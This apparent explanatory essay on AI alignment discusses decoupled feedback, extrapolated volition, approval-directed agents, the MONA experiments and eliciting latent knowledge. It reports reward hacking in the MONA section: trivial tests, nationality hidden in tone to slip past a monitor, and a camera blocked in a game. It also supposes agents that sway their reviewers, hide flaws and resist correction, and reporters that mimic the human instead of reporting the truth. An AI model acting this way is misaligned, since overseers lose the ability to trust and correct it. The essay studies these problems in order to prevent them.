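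An action can raise the rating by improving people's lives or by making them easier to please. A system that compares many actions and takes the one whose results get the highest rating may choose the second kind without any hostile purpose. Christiano and colleagues point out that this kind may be much easier to carry out than, say, earning money for people in a competitive economy.

*Decoupled feedback* removes this reward by asking people whom the action or future has not affected for their judgments. In the invented ratings below, an AI system can either improve a city's hospitals or show everyone the advertisement.

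| Who gives the rating | Better hospitals | Paperclip advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| People today | 70 | 5 |
| People in each future, rating their own | 75 | 99 |
| People in the hospital future, rating both | 75 | 5 |
| People in the paperclip future, rating both | 20 | 99 |

In hindsight, the advertisement wins by 99 to 75. People today reject it, and so do people in the hospital future, whom the advertisement never reached. But the paperclip enthusiasts would rate the hospitals poorly, because hospitals make few paperclips. Asking people in one future to judge another is therefore not enough, because somebody must first decide which future's people to trust.

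### How foresight slides back into hindsight

People today can easily see that something has gone wrong in the paperclip future, but they would find a realistic future much harder to judge. Suppose the forecast for the settlement shows minds that divide and merge, follow unfamiliar customs, and spend most of their time on activities we have no words for. People today can't tell whether this is a good way to live. They can see that the inhabitants look happy and describe their lives as excellent, so they may be tempted to rank the possible settlements by how happy the inhabitants look.

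The evaluation would still happen before the launch, but it would rely on the opinions people would hold after the launch had changed them. The advertisement would also pass, since the paperclip makers look happy too.

The form of the forecast can have the same effect. If an AI system predicts what cameras in the settlement will record, people today still have to judge what they see. But if it predicts a settler's report on life there, the settler has already done the judging, and a manipulated settler would write a favorable report.

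Christiano agrees that realistic futures are far too complicated for people today to judge. He and his colleagues use "flourishing-prime" for bad futures that are very hard to tell apart from flourishing ones. One response is to avoid judging such futures by using approval-directed agents, whose overseers rate single actions, and another is to look for a wiser judge.

### People after idealised reflection

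In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred's *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* extends this idea to all of humanity. It is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. An AI system would work out these wishes and act on them where they agreed. Yudkowsky describes three things that can make a wish harder to act on:

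- *Spread* is unpredictability. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can work out.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

A strong and clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference held by 60%, so agreement between people's wishes is not a majority vote. Warnings need less agreement than positive instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to work out, the attempt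 should fail visibly and safely.

An idealised judge has several advantages. It corrects false beliefs, as hindsight did for the shoppers, and it can also correct desires that people regret having. For example, Fred might want to kill a man he hates while sincerely believing that hatred is never a reason to kill. The judge also need not live in the future that the action creates, so the action cannot cause the judge to approve of it.

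The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that this judge would give a single answer. He examines the theory that something is valuable for a person *because* an idealised version of that person would value it. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The light computes something that is probably not conscious and that the present Joe has no concepts for. Galaxy Joe would consider it a ridiculously severe mistake for the present Joe to create a world of happy puppies instead.

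If moral truths existed independently of anyone's attitudes, we could ask how good galaxy Joe is at finding them. On the theory Carlsmith is examining, no such truths exist, so the only thing that could give galaxy Joe authority is the process that produced him. People therefore need to know which processes are legitimate, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each way of choosing them:

- Requiring full information leaves too much open, because people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values. A novel that contains no falsehoods might turn most of its readers into egoists, and nothing in the facts shows whether this is insight or brainwashing.
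- People could use the kind of reflection they favour now. But their present views about how to reflect may conflict, and treating those views as final means that they can never be mistaken.
- They could use the kind they would favour after reflecting, but this is circular. Someone whom a manipulator had brainwashed into loving paperclips might sincerely describe the brainwashing as an ideal form of reflection.

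Having a thousand copies of oneself check every step doesn't solve the problem, because one can always ask for more copies to check the first thousand.

Carlsmith still sees a use for reflection. Many kinds of reflection may lead to similar conclusions, and hardly any would lead him to devote his life to eating bricks. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers to be trusted to different degrees, and he thinks people will have to choose some of their values for themselves. One reader of his essay added that people who are unsure of their values have little to lose by relying on reflection, while people with firm convictions might lose something they think worth fighting for.

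If Carlsmith is right, reflection is better at ruling options out than at choosing between the rest, which fits Yudkowsky's greater trust in warnings. A government could reject a charter if nearly every kind of reflection led people to condemn it, but it might get no clear answer about whether to launch the ships or wait.

### Passing the judgement on

Christiano and colleagues suggest reaching wiser judges gradually. People today can't judge a civilisation a thousand years from now, but they may be able to tell whether next year's people will be in a good position to take over the judging. The original proposal uses steps of about a day, and Christiano has also described it in steps of a year. It works roughly as follows:

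1. An AI system considers many possible actions and predicts what each would do to people over the next year.
2. Today's people ask it simple questions about those possible futures, such as whether the people in them are safe and well fed. They then choose the future people whom they would most trust to judge next.
3. The system predicts whom those people would choose, then whom the next ones would choose, and so on for a long time.
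4. By the end of the chain, people have learned enough to judge long-term outcomes. The system takes the action that it predicts they would like best.

In one example, a person compares two versions of herself tomorrow, one from a future where the AI system has locked the door and one from a future where it hasn't. If the second version has missed a meal, she may prefer to trust the first, without having to work out how a missed meal would affect the next thousand years. She can also choose to trust someone wiser than herself, or even a machine.

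The feedback is decoupled because everyone in the chain compares possible futures instead of rating the one they live in. Making the people in one future easy to please doesn't raise its rating, because other people give the rating.

The proposal assumes that the AI system will report honestly what it knows about each future, which is itself a hard problem. But the system need not predict the final judges' opinions in any detail. Until people know what they want, it can keep them safe and gather resources for them to use later. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, about work at his Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano says he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to figure out what they want. He does not want it to replace their own moral thinking.

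Small errors could compound over a long chain of handovers. If each handover preserves a share *k* of what mattered and nobody repairs the losses, the share left after *n* handovers is *k* to the power *n*.

| Share kept at each handover | After 10 handovers | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Repairs make a big difference. If each handover loses 1% of what is left, but people then recover a tenth of everything that is missing, the share that survives settles at about 92%, however long the chain. The danger is losses that nobody notices, because people will not try to recover a value if they no longer see its absence as a loss.

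Christiano and colleagues accept that the chain could go wrong, and consider the risk reasonable and essentially inevitable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and rely on that later self to choose well. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing buckets of water towards a fire. Christiano has called the chain "a bit scary" but not really worse than the way each of us already plans the next year.

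This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the chain introduces a new kind of risk, because after a century a society without AI might also have kept only 37% of what mattered. But the answer doesn't show that the losses would stay as small as in ordinary life, where conditions usually change slowly enough for people to notice mistakes.

People may also fail to notice manipulation from one step to the next. A woman looking at her self of tomorrow can check whether she has eaten, but not whether an advertisement has begun to change her values. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with this by comparing many versions of her. Suppose she could see any of 1,000 advertisements that all look equally harmless. If 999 of the resulting versions of her think a life spent making paperclips would be a waste, and one is enthusiastic, the AI system should give little weight to that one.

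Relying on the typical result can also go wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people stay sane only in air very like Earth's, and slowly go mad in most other atmospheres. An AI system that compared many possible atmospheres would find that most future people went mad, and might conclude that madness was the correct result of reflection. Christiano and colleagues therefore favour the conditions most like those in which humans have lived. This is sensible, but a settlement in space has to depart from many of those conditions, and a society of uploads has to depart from nearly all of them.

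Christiano admits another weakness. Someone in a possible future might realise that their society had made a serious mistake years earlier. They would have a strong reason to keep quiet, because if they reported it, the AI system might choose a different path and their future would never come about.

### Whether helpful AI could corrupt the judges

An AI system could damage people's judgement without anyone intending it. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that developers should not assume that humans are safe, because people's moral instincts, like trained AI systems, may fail in situations unlike those that shaped them. AI that faithfully helps its users could put them in such situations very quickly, particularly if it speeds up technology more than it speeds up moral and philosophical thinking.

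Dai's example is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is all right to shut the game down. It might matter whether she saves it first, whether she ever plans to run it again, and whether identical creatures live in other copies of the game. But leaving it running might waste resources that could have done more good elsewhere.

In the discussion that followed, another writer said that instinct is a safety check against the dangers of reflection. If a grand theory implies that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, the gut feeling that this is wrong ought to win. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, and later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other. This seems wiser than relying on either alone, but it doesn't settle what to do when they disagree about the game.

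Dai has also proposed giving the final say to idealised people who live in a safe, familiar, simulated environment. A critic said he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from far away. Christiano replied that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views. But they would then face the problem Paul describes, because they would have to decide beforehand whether the experience would teach them something or just change what they cared about.

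Corruption of this kind would be hard to measure, because an AI system could also change people's opinions by giving them good arguments. Researchers would need a way to separate influences that people welcome from those they would reject.

Christiano suggests that people decide in advance which influences they want, instead of trying to spot every manipulative one. Dai has pointed out that even this may be difficult, because people's values develop largely through contact with other people, who compete for status and followers and will have AI advisers of their own. Most of us would want to allow a friend's sincere argument, but the friend may have got it from a system built to persuade.

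## Judging actions instead of whole futures

All the judges in the previous section eventually have to say whether a whole future would be good. In an older proposal by Paul Christiano, the overseer rates only the action that an AI system is about to take. This is a kind of foresight evaluation, but it doesn't require anyone to describe a good civilisation for the year one million.

### The approval-directed agent

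In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An *approval-directed agent* therefore chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[V(a)], where V(a) is the rating the overseer would give to *a*.

An agent with a utility function over outcomes chooses the action a that maximises Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where P is its own forecast of each outcome o and U represents the values its developers gave it. In chess, such an agent plays the move most likely to win, even if no human can see why the move is good, whereas an approval-directed agent plays the move its overseer would think best.

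The agent predicts how the overseer would score an action from 0 to 1 if they understood the situation and had a few hours to judge it, so the overseer doesn't have to rate every action.

The two designs also fail in different ways. Suppose developers give a settlement adviser a utility function that counts every running mind as a human being, and later regret it. The adviser has a reason to hide the problem and resist correction, because a corrected adviser would produce fewer minds. An approval-directed adviser does mediocre work if its overseer is apathetic and rates plans after a quick glance. Christiano expects people to notice this soon, unless the overseer approves of concealing it.

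An approval-directed agent also commits its developers to very little. They don't have to decide in advance how to count copied minds, because the agent will do whatever the overseer most approves of when the question comes up. This is attractive for people whose values are underdefined. It helps less with the settlement ships, where the question comes up just before an irreversible decision.

### Two boxes and a diamond

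Christiano's main argument is that judging actions is much easier than judging whole futures, which would require people to become radically wiser. He argues in *Abstract approval-direction* that the overseer needs to know everything an AI system knows "and nothing more" to rate an action well enough to guide the system.

In his example, one of two boxes holds a diamond. People could find out which one if they reflected for long enough, but the agent has to choose with the evidence and time it has. Suppose its evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A. An overseer with the same evidence and the same time to think will also favour A, so the agent takes A. The agent still takes A if the overseer knows exactly where the diamond is because, on the agent's evidence, there is a 70% chance that the overseer will approve.

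Problems arise when the overseer knows less than the agent. Suppose the overseer has seen only part of the evidence, and that part favors B. The agent predicts that the overseer will approve of B and takes it, even though it knows that A is the better bet. Christiano's argument therefore removes the need for extreme wisdom but requires the overseer to know what the agent knows, which is also a hard problem.

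The example also leaves out the problem of deciding how good an outcome is, since everyone wants the diamond. An overseer could learn every fact that the settlement adviser knows and still be unsure whether to score a digital society at 100 or −50.

### Why ratings have to show the stakes

How the overseer assigns ratings matters a great deal. Christiano imagines an agent that can drive across a bridge or avoid it. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and believes the overseer knows for certain whether it will.

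Suppose the overseer always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing the bridge is best if the bridge is safe, which is 99% likely, so crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01. The agent crosses, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to save a few minutes.

These ratings show which action is best but not by how much, like the plain ranking in the umbrella example. Christiano suggests two remedies and thinks the overseer should probably use both. One is to make the ratings reflect how much better or worse each outcome is. Say a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets −1,000 and the detour gets 0.9. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, so the agent takes the detour. It would drive across only if the chance of collapse was below about 1 in 10,000.

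The other remedy is to rate the action on what the agent knew. Driving across the bridge without knowing that it is safe then gets a bad rating, even if the bridge holds.

| How the overseer rates | Driving | Detour | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 for the rest | 0.99 | 0.01 | Drives |
| By the stakes | −9.01 | 0.9 | Takes the detour |
| 1 for the best action given the agent's knowledge, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 | Takes the detour |

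The first method would make the agent reckless with the settlement ships. If an overseer prefers a digital society to waiting, and waiting to collapse, and launching has a 0.7 chance of producing a digital society and a 0.3 chance of causing collapse, then launching has an expected rating of 0.7 and waiting 0.3. The agent would launch no matter how terrible the overseer thought a collapse would be.

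### What the change of question gains

Ratings that reflect the stakes bring back the expected-value formula. To rate the launch, the overseer has to estimate the chance of collapse and how bad it would be. If they were clueless about the long-run effects before, giving the action a single rating doesn't change that.

Some things do improve. As with any foresight evaluation, the rating comes from people whom the action has not yet changed.

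Many bad plans are also easy to reject without judging the whole future. Christiano borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI system considers taking apart its user's brain to learn exactly what the user values. It might be very hard to tell whether the resulting future would be better, but any user can say no to the plan.

The third gain is a practical one, which is that people can rate real actions now and developers can train systems on those ratings. Nobody can supply reliable ratings of futures a billion years long.

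How much this helps depends on how much of the future the action settles. If the adviser proposes another year of tests on the ships' engines, the overseer can judge that without a theory of population ethics. But launching the ships under a charter that nobody can change settles so much that rating the launch is close to rating the whole future. Dividing the preparations into small steps makes each of them easier to judge, but the overseer still has to judge the launch.

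### When a good action looks bad

An approval-directed agent acts only on plans that look good to both it and its overseer, so the weaker judge limits its performance. If the adviser found a charter that was much safer for reasons nobody could follow, the overseer would rate it poorly and the adviser would drop it.

Christiano offers several answers. Because the agent only predicts the overseer's judgement, it can base its prediction on far more thought than anyone would have time to give each decision. The overseer can have assistants and powerful computers, and can also rate small internal decisions, such as which line of play a chess program examines next. Billions of sensible decisions like these could make the program a much better player than the overseer. Finally, an agent that people already trust can help them oversee a more capable successor.

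That last answer matters most for decisions about the far future, because more hours and more assistants won't make today's people wise enough. It relies on each overseer recognising a better overseer, so small errors could build up, as they could in the chain of judges. Christiano is only cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents can be as useful as agents with goals.

### Actions that sway the reviewer

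An agent that searches for highly rated actions may find ones that get high ratings without being good. For example, a settlement plan might include a moving description of the settlers' children that makes its risks easy to overlook. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano accepts that if developers train an agent on human ratings, just viewing its proposed actions could distort the reviewer's judgement. He notes that some researchers consider this reason enough to reject the approach.

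Christiano's most ambitious answer is to make the agent's thinking approval-directed too. The agent would take each reasoning step because the overseer would approve of it. An overseer would not approve of a search for wording that fools them, so the agent would never start one. But nobody knows whether developers can build a capable agent this way without goals of its own appearing somewhere inside it. Christiano called this probably the most important question for further work.

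Christiano also suggests keeping the imagined review short and ordinary. Someone who thinks for a thousand years might come to care about different things, or decide that they are living in a simulation, while a few hours under normal conditions should leave a person's values much as they were. But a few hours may not be enough to understand what the agent understands. He considers it an open question whether even week-long sessions with AI assistants would be enough.

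### The MONA experiments

A decade after Christiano's proposal, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind put a related idea into practice in *MONA* (2025). They study reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Ordinarily this training favours actions that lead to high total reward over a whole task, including reward that arrives much later. A system can then learn *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The worst cases may take several steps, with early ones that look harmless.

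MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It trains each action only on the reward for that step:

reward for the step = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that would only work later, unless the set-up itself earns approval. It still has an incentive to make a single step look better than it is.

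Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. Two of the tasks used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, both methods used the same ratings and differed only in how far ahead they counted ratings when training on each action.

In one experiment, a model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote a program. A second model rated the tests for correctness, and the program's reward depended mainly on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. This model earned less measured reward overall but did better on separate,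 high-quality tests not used in training.

**Deciding on loans.** The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers made up the data so that the "correct" answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Accepting only applicants whose income exceeded their expenses gave the correct answer just 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

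A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. Ordinary training still produced scores above 0.4, with almost no penalties from the monitor. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally but stressed the "extremely low" margin of an English teacher with identical figures. Swapping the nationalities sharply reduced the model's performance. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference.

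In a simple game on a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a program is meant to push one box into a hole. It gets a point for each box, but a camera ends the game once it sees a box go in. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. MONA training produced the intended behaviour, and it also removed the trick from a program that always used it at the start.

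These results show that looking only one step ahead can prevent hacking that the overseer wouldn't have noticed, but they depend partly on the rater. In an interview, Daniel Filan asked MONA's co-author David Lindner why the model didn't write trivial tests anyway, since they were correct and quick to write. Lindner thought the rating model scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers did not test a rater without that tendency. Lindner considers the rater a fair stand-in for a person who finds ten identical tests odd without knowing what is wrong with them.

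The tasks were also artificial. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at the problems for training to improve it. Lindner said the team had hoped for much more realistic tests but had not managed it.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

In the main box-game experiments, a program that already played exactly as intended supplied the approval. Nobody has such a perfect guide to settling space. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing that program with a learned overseer, which estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended play and subtracted the probability that it belonged to cheating.

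The table compares his best result with the original results, which he took from data that the MONA team had released.

| Training | Blocked the camera to cheat | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the program never cheated but usually failed to do the job. Heath points out that a program this incompetent has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. He trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of his results come from single runs. With more training, the program might have learned to play properly or to cheat.

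Farquhar and colleagues tested flawed approval by adding random errors to the perfect version. As the errors grew, the program had to look further ahead to do well, which made cheating more likely. Even with large errors, it could do well without cheating if it looked ahead by the right distance. But random errors are a milder problem than an overseer who makes the same mistake about digital minds every time.

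### The price in performance

On the tasks above, the reward lost by using MONA was mostly reward that the system should not have had. Where the reward is accurate, losing it means the system does worse at the intended task. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program that needed human approval for each move would have had trouble learning it.

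Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is the best example. Lee thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and commentators found it strange but not foolish. Some of the AI's opening moves made sense to people only after they looked about ten moves ahead. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

There is some reason to expect that it could. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action is the value an expert could achieve by taking over after it, an agent trained perfectly on this approval does at least as well as the expert. Judging ideas is also easier than having them, at least in fields where people can recognise good ones. Lindner says he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he could never have thought of.

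Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for AI systems whose plans people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually find and fix.

### How much the approval may depend on results

Showing overseers what an action leads to, in order to improve their ratings, could bring back the hacking. This happened when Farquhar and colleagues did something similar in the loan task. They replaced the rating of each summary with the result of a loan decision that a separate, unchanging model made from it. The system being trained learned to write summaries whose tone steered that model towards the applicant's nationality.

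They describe six ways of producing approval, from roughly the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.
3. A better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the estimate.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulation, and the result sets the rating.
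5. The agent finishes the task in the simulation, and the result sets the rating.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the result sets the rating.

The last of these is ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. Even the third has a weakness, because traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer why.

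This is a problem for Christiano, who lists hindsight among the overseer's resources. It also seems to conflict with the shopping experiment in *RLHS*, where ratings given after simulated results made a chatbot more honest. But that experiment dealt with misleading answers within a single conversation, and MONA doesn't prevent those. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep the overseer's ratings independent of results and deal with misleading answers in other ways.

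Even when a rating doesn't depend on an action's real results, it can depend on the results the overseer imagines. Filan raised this objection, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, with Lindner. Suppose an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines the rest. They predict a bestseller but don't realise that it will be propaganda for AI. They approve the paragraph, and the system learns to write more openings like it.

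Filan concluded that a middling amount of foresight is the most dangerous. An overseer who can't see that a plan will produce an impressive result has no special reason to approve it. One who foresees both the result and the sketchy means will reject it. One who foresees the result but not the means will rate the plan highly. Lindner thought this last case would be fairly rare, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

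It seems less rare for the settlement ships, since an overseer could easily foresee contented settlers without knowing what had made them so.

### How big a step can be

MONA works only against tricks that take more than one step, so developers have to decide how much an agent may do between ratings. Longer steps give the agent more room to find good ideas the overseer would not have had, but also more room to do harm. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people can't recover from.

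An hour of work on a research problem might pass that test, but launching the ships under a permanent charter would not, even if the adviser had worked on it only briefly. Training the adviser with MONA could make it less likely to arrange the earlier steps to make the launch look good, but the overseer would still have to decide whether to launch.

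## Checking what an agent believes its overseer would endorse

Before an AI adviser recommends launching the settlement ships, it may be unable to find out from its overseer whether a digital society would be good. The overseer may be unavailable or may never have thought about the question. The adviser then has to rely on its own belief that the overseer would endorse such a society.

The belief is that a person would approve of an action if they considered it under certain conditions, including what they know, how long they think and whom they talk to. For endorsement on reflection, those conditions usually never occur, so nobody will hear the answer the adviser tried to predict.

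Such a belief can be wrong in four ways.

| What is wrong | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about the action | The adviser gives the digital society a 0.7 chance when the evidence supports 0.4 | Better forecasts and tests |
| A false model of the overseer | The adviser thinks the overseer cares about total welfare, but they care about the continuity of human life | Asking the overseer about cases they understand |
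| A contestable choice of conditions | The overseer would approve after a year among uploaded people and refuse after a year in a monastery | No test, because people have to choose the conditions |
| No settled answer | The overseer would approve or refuse depending on which argument they heard first | Asking the same question in several ways |

Better evidence can correct an adviser's mistakes about the facts and about the overseer, but it can't settle whether the overseer's answer after a year among the uploads or after a year in the monastery should count. An adviser could predict both answers perfectly and still pick the one that suits its plan.

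### How sure the adviser has to be

Suppose the adviser knows that its overseer holds one of two sets of values. Launching is worth 67 if the overseer would endorse total welfare and −38 if they would endorse the continuity of human life. Waiting is worth 40 either way. If the adviser gives probability *q* to total welfare, and the two scales are comparable, launching is worth

67q − 38(1 − q) = 105q − 38,

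which is more than 40 only if *q* is above 78 ÷ 105, or about 0.74.

The adviser should wait if *q* is 0.7, which makes launching worth 35.5, but launch if *q* is 0.8, which makes it worth 46. So the decision depends on whether the adviser is 70% or 80% sure of something that nobody can observe. The launch happens only once, and it would take roughly 200 cases of a repeated event to tell a 70% rate from an 80% rate with reasonable confidence.

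An adviser could easily make the mistake of treating the most likely values as certain. It would then launch at a *q* of 0.51, believing the launch to be worth 67 when its expected value was less than 16.

The threshold also moves with the forecast. If *p* is the chance that launching leads to the digital society, launching is worth 110p − 10 on the total-welfare scale and −40p − 10 on the continuity scale, which gives these thresholds:

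| Chance of the digital society | Confidence in total welfare needed to launch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 |

Even an adviser that was certain of the forecast would need to be more than 60% sure of the overseer's values. If the forecast has less than about a 45% chance of being right, no amount of confidence in those values is enough.

The assumption that the two scales are comparable matters just as much. Launching gains 27 points over waiting on one scale and loses 78 on the continuity scale. If a continuity point should count double, the loss becomes 156 and the threshold rises to 0.85. If it should count half, the threshold falls to 0.59. Someone who cares about continuity would make the same choices in all three cases, so we can't learn the right weight from their choices.

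Using *q* also assumes that the overseer would settle on an answer. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 60% chance that the overseer would settle on total welfare, a 20% chance that they would settle on continuity, and a 20% chance that they would never settle. If the adviser ignores the last possibility, the probability of total welfare rises to 75%, and launching narrowly wins with a score of 40.75. If it treats the lack of an answer as a refusal, with the same score of −38, launching scores only 25. The adviser needs a rule for this case that the overseer's values don't supply.

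### Why success on ordinary cases is weak evidence

Suppose the adviser has correctly predicted 970 of 1,000 decisions the overseer made about roads, schools and flood barriers. This record gives the overseer excellent reason to trust the adviser's *q* about the next flood barrier. It is weaker evidence about decisions where total welfare conflicts with the continuity of human life, because the same option was best for both in nearly all the past decisions. If the two conflicted in only 40, and the adviser got 30 of those right, its success rate on the cases that matter is 75% rather than 97%.

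More cases of the same kind wouldn't help much. One adviser might have learned the overseer's values, and another a rule that matches those values whenever the options are familiar. If both are right 97% of the time on familiar options, a long run of successes is equally likely from either, so someone who starts out thinking the two equally probable should still think so after a million familiar decisions. The CoinRun player also had a record of success until researchers moved the coin.

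The checkable cases also make the adviser look more accurate than it is overall. People can check a prediction when the overseer understands the options, has a view and is around to state it, and those same conditions make the view easier to predict.

Even on cases that can be checked, it matters a lot where the adviser gets its picture of its overseer. *TIGER* (2026) trained models to predict which of two research ideas a rater would prefer. The raters were two human researchers and three AI models, and each trained model learned from one rater's scores.

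| Trained on ratings by | Correct on researcher 1 | Correct on researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 77% | 80% |
| The other researcher | 75% | 75% |
| Terra (AI) | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 (AI) | 60% | 53% |
| Haiku (AI) | 54% | 46% |

The model that learned from Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini's choices 91% of the time, but it predicted the second researcher's choices no better than chance. If an overseer asks several AI systems what people would think and the systems agree, the overseer may have learned mostly that the systems resemble each other. The experiment included only two human researchers, which is too few to show how much people differ, and their tastes were fairly similar.

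### Two ways to answer a question

Getting the facts about an action is hard, even if the adviser already has them. Christiano and colleagues explain why with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's many locks and machines. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they like.

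Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might end with a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, and people would approve because they would still see a diamond in the video. Yet the predictor's calculations must reflect the swap somehow, or it could not have predicted the video so well. Getting an AI system to report such facts is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

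The obvious approach is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train it on easy cases, where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that might result:

- The *direct translator* puts the predictor's own picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether that is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad.
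- The *human simulator* looks only at the plan and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | What a person would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | Gone | In the room | In the room |

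Training rewards a reporter for matching the answers people give. When nothing happens or the theft is obvious, the direct translator and the human simulator both match every answer, so they get the same score and training may produce either one. Adding harder cases can make matters worse. If people are fooled in 10 cases out of 1,000, the direct translator matches 990 of their answers and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the human simulator, which repeats their mistakes.

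The two are especially easy to confuse when the question is about endorsement, because the answer is itself a prediction of what a human would say. For an honest plan to build a school, "Would the overseer approve if they knew what the adviser knows?" and "Would the overseer approve after reading the adviser's proposal?" have the same answer. The answers can differ when the proposal leaves something out. An adviser trained on approved proposals could learn to predict the overseer's reaction to the proposal and sincerely describe that as what the overseer would endorse.

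Christiano and colleagues consider only narrow questions, which have plain answers that people would understand. A direct translator could report that the settlers can't leave, or that the ships' engines will probably fail. It would correct factual errors in the adviser's belief, but it has nothing to translate when asked how good a digital society would be.

### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

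Christiano and colleagues test each solution by looking for any case, however unlikely, in which it could fail. Their objections show that a solution isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that it would fail in practice.

One solution is to let a trusted person run the vault and try to fool the other people watching. The operator knows what happened, so their answers are right even when the watchers are wrong. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while a watcher checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that copies the watcher gets this case wrong, but one that imitates an extremely thorough human would check all 100 and answer correctly. It would still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

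People could use AI assistants to learn more about the world, so that they understood such attacks too. Christiano and colleagues reply that finding patterns by training a large model may take far less work than explaining them. For example, a program that predicts how a protein folds may take much less work to train than one that can also tell biologists why it folds that way. Explaining some of what the predictor has learned could then take more work than is practical.

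Developers could also penalise reporters for being complicated. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, so the penalty favours the direct translator as long as the dictionary is short. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model of the world gets larger and less like ours, and eventually simulating a person is simpler.

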